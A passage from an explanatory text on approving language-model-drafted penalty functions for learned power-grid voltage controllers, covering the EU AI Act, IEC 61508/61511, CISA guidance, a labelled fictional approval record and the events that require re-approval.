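A broader reading relies on the duty to make the system's limitations understandable. Supervisors can hardly understand a policy's limitations if nobody has told them that it will let a bus voltage sag to 0.93 whenever this saves more than about 3 euros. This supports telling them about the penalty, but it doesn't give them a right to approve it.

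The literal reading seems stronger, but other parts of the Act partly fill the gap. Article 11 requires technical documentation, which under Annex IV must include what the system optimises for, the relevance of its parameters, the reasons for the main design choices, and test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. A penalty function and its weights fit this description well, so the provider has to document them. But an operator who buys the controller and wants a say in approving the penalty has to negotiate that in the contract.

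Article 14 also mentions automation bias by name, and requires the provider to enable supervisors to remain aware of it, especially when the system's output is a recommendation. This duty concerns the high-risk system in use, so it does not literally protect an engineer reviewing a penalty drafted by a language model, although that engineer faces much the same risk. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and question whether awareness is enough. The same objection applies to penalty review, because an on-screen warning will do little for an engineer who has twenty penalties to approve by Friday, and only the engineer's employer can change the deadline.

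### Operator, vendor and model provider

Under the Act, the provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses it. When several organisations have shaped a penalty, each one's duties depend on what it did.

| Situation | Provider of the controller | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor trains and sells a finished controller | Vendor | How much the operator learns about the penalty |
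| An operator builds a controller with a general-purpose language model | Operator, who is also the deployer | What help the language model's provider owes |
| An operator changes the penalty in a vendor's controller and retrains it | Possibly the operator | Whether the change is a "substantial modification" |

In the first case, the operator still has duties as a deployer, such as following the vendor's instructions and assigning oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In the third case, the operator may take over the provider's duties. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) summarises the rule as covering deployers who substantially modify a third-party system or repurpose it for a high-risk use. If the vendor planned for retraining within stated bounds and assessed it in advance, the change probably isn't a substantial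 modification, so an operator should ask for those bounds before buying.

The European Union's 2026 amendments strengthen the position of an operator who becomes the provider in this way. The original provider must supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, so the operator should check the terms of use for such a clause.

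A separate rule requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any supplier whose models, tools or services are "used or integrated" in it. Whether this covers a language model that wrote the penalty is debatable, because the model was a tool for building the controller but no part of it remains in the finished product. Until a court or regulator decides, an operator who builds a controller is safest assuming that the language model's provider will accept no responsibility for the penalty. Liability for any damage depends on other laws and on the contracts.

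### What the functional-safety standards require

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly, such as a relay disconnecting an overloaded line. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems that provide it. IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants such as refineries. Neither is itself a law, but regulators and contracts often require them. A network operator can use IEC 61511 as a model even where it isn't required.

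Both standards begin with a hazard analysis, which leads to a safety requirements specification. For each protective function, IEC 61511 requires this specification to cover, among other things, the safe state, the measurement and its trip point, the response time, the required reliability, the response to faults, and the rules for bypassing and resetting the function. The earlier rule that a low voltage must recover within 10 minutes includes a measurement, a threshold and a deadline, but leaves out what should happen if the meter fails and who may suspend the rule. Even a perfect translation of the rule would therefore be only part of a safety requirements specification.

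IEC 61511 also allows an operator to count on the ordinary control system to reduce risk by a factor of at most 10. Suppose that once a year the network gets into a condition that could damage equipment, and the operator will tolerate damage only once in 2,000 years. If the learned controller and its filter run in the ordinary control system, independent protective relays have to supply the remaining factor of 200, so they may fail at most 0.5% of the times they are needed. This corresponds to safety integrity level 2 on a scale from 1 to 4. If the dangerous condition results from an error that the controller and the filter share, such as one in a generated specification, the operator cannot count on either of them to reduce the risk. The relays then have to supply the whole factor of 2,000, with a failure rate of at most 0.05%, which is level 3.

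The standards also require independent assessors. IEC 61508 calls for an independent person, department or organisation, depending on how serious the consequences could be. IEC 61511 requires the assessment team to include at least one senior, competent person from outside the project's design team. A second language model can help that person but can't replace them.

The standards do little to encourage machine learning inside a safety function. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at safety integrity levels 2 to 4. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that sets no requirements, distinguishes AI that performs a safety function from AI that helps to develop one. It also distinguishes technology that existing standards can cover from technology they can't yet cover.

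The part of IEC 61508 on software tools is more useful for generated specifications. It puts compilers, and other tools whose output can contribute to the running program, in its strictest class. A language model that writes a formula for a safety-rated filter belongs in that class, because an error in the formula becomes an error in the filter. The standard calls for evidence that such a tool conforms to its specification or documentation, which nobody can fully supply for a language model. Without that evidence, the operator needs effective measures to control the effects of the tool's errors. The tests, back-translation and independent limits described in earlier sections can serve as these measures, so they are more than good practice if the filter is safety-rated.

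Management of change is the procedure for approving modifications before anyone makes them. IEC 61508 requires an analysis of how a modification affects safety. The team then returns to the earliest stage affected and repeats every later stage. In the United States, the workplace-safety agency OSHA legally requires management of change at plants that handle large amounts of highly hazardous chemicals, but exempts like-for-like replacements. A retrained policy shouldn't count as like-for-like even if its penalty is unchanged, because its behaviour may differ.

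### Guidance on AI in operational technology

On 3 December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies from the United States and six other countries published voluntary guidance on using AI in operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The main reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can hallucinate.

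Whether a language model makes a safety decision when it writes a penalty depends on the procedure. In RL2, the model sets the penalty weight without anyone's approval, so it effectively makes the safety decision. If the operator first sets minimum penalty weights and an engineer tests the model's draft, people make the decision. The second arrangement is easier to reconcile with the guidance, provided that the engineer is really free to reject the draft.

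The agencies recommend using the existing change-management process for suggestions from passive AI systems. They advise more caution with AI that acts directly on equipment, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. A generated penalty begins as a passive system's suggestion to an engineer, but the policy trained with it eventually acts on equipment directly. An operator therefore needs separate approvals for the penalty and the policy.

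CISA and its partners also suggest what to ask of vendors. The contract should describe the AI features in detail and let the operator disable them under agreed conditions. The vendor should report any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. For generated specifications, an operator could add the right to see the penalty function and to be told of any change to it before an update. CISA and its partners call for clear roles among everyone involved, but state that "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety."

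### A model approval record

The record below is a fictional example for the 33-bus network. In the formula, d is again the distance outside the band.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | All 33 buses stay between 0.95 and 1.05. Owner: head of network operations. |
| Set before generation | One bus at 0.93 for 15 minutes costs at least 3 euros. One bus at 0.85 is worse than ten at 0.94. |
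| Hazards handled elsewhere | Line overloads: separate penalty and protective relays. Battery charge below 20%: runtime safety filter. |
| Generator | Language model's name, exact version and settings; date; engineer who ran it |
| Prompt | Full text, including every feedback message |
| Generated text | Average over all buses of 5,000 × d + 50,000 × d². Code attached, no human edits. |
| Failed tests | First candidate, 5,000 × d, charged 15.15 euros for both ranked cases. One of five policies trained with the second candidate let a bus fall to 0.944 with a line out of service. |
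| Passed tests | Second candidate: 3.64 euros for one bus at 0.93; 30.30 for one at 0.85 and 16.67 for ten at 0.94. Policy 3: no violations on 365 random unseen days or 40 difficult ones. |
| Known gaps | The simulator leaves out transformer temperature. |
| Approved item | Policy 3 with filter version 2. Any retraining needs new approval. |
| Approver and reviewer | Names, roles, date and a one-sentence reason. The reviewer took no part in the design. |
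| Conditions of validity | Current network layout, evening demand up to 5.5 megawatts, battery at full capacity, filter switched on |
| Fallback | Previous rule-based controller. Any shift supervisor may switch to it. |
| Expiry | 12 months after approval |

The record has to include the generated text because the prompt alone can't reproduce it. Developers usually build some randomness into language models, as CISA and its partners note, so the same prompt can produce a different function. The company that runs the model may also withdraw the version that generated the text. A digital fingerprint of the code, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file, lets an investigator confirm that the code in use is the code that was approved.

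The record includes the failed tests because a later engineer might otherwise simplify the formula by removing the squared term. The tests show that, without this term, one bus at 0.85 would receive the same penalty as ten buses at 0.94 combined, contrary to the operator's ranking. The record also includes the failed policy to explain why the approval covers a single policy and not the penalty in general.

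Software can fill in the prompt, version and test results, but people should supply the requirement, the known gaps and the reason for approval.

### Events that require new approval

Some changes invalidate an approval even though the code stays the same. Suppose the operator connects a new housing estate and the network grows from 33 buses to 41. The penalty averages over all buses, so the amount for one bus at 0.93 falls from 120/33 = 3.64 euros to 120/41 = 2.93 euros, which is below the operator's minimum.

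| Event | What may no longer hold | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New buses | Price of a violation | Recalculate prices, then retrain and retest |
| New, failed or weakened battery | The policy's schedule, the filter's reserve and any limit learned from old recordings | Update the equipment model, then retrain and retest |
| Customers moved to another line | Predicted voltages | Update the network model, then retrain and retest |
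| New voltage standard | The requirement itself | Start a new record |
| Demand above 5.5 megawatts | Test results | Add days with higher demand, then retrain and retest |
| Replaced or recalibrated meter | Adjustments learned from the old readings | Compare old and new readings, then replay recent days |
| Override that reveals a new hazard | The list of hazards | Add the hazard and repeat the review of the rules |
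| New version of the language model | Nothing, until someone generates a new function | Treat any new function as a new specification |

To catch these events, the operator should add a question about learned controllers to the forms already filled in by the people who install batteries or redraw the network, since they may not know that a penalty depends on their work. The monitoring system can check other conditions automatically and raise an alarm when, for example, demand passes 5.5 megawatts.

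Urgent changes need a shorter version of the same record. For example, the temporary rule that kept the battery at 60% until the evening peak should have an owner, a reason and an expiry date. Otherwise it may keep blocking useful discharges long after the retrained policy has made it unnecessary.
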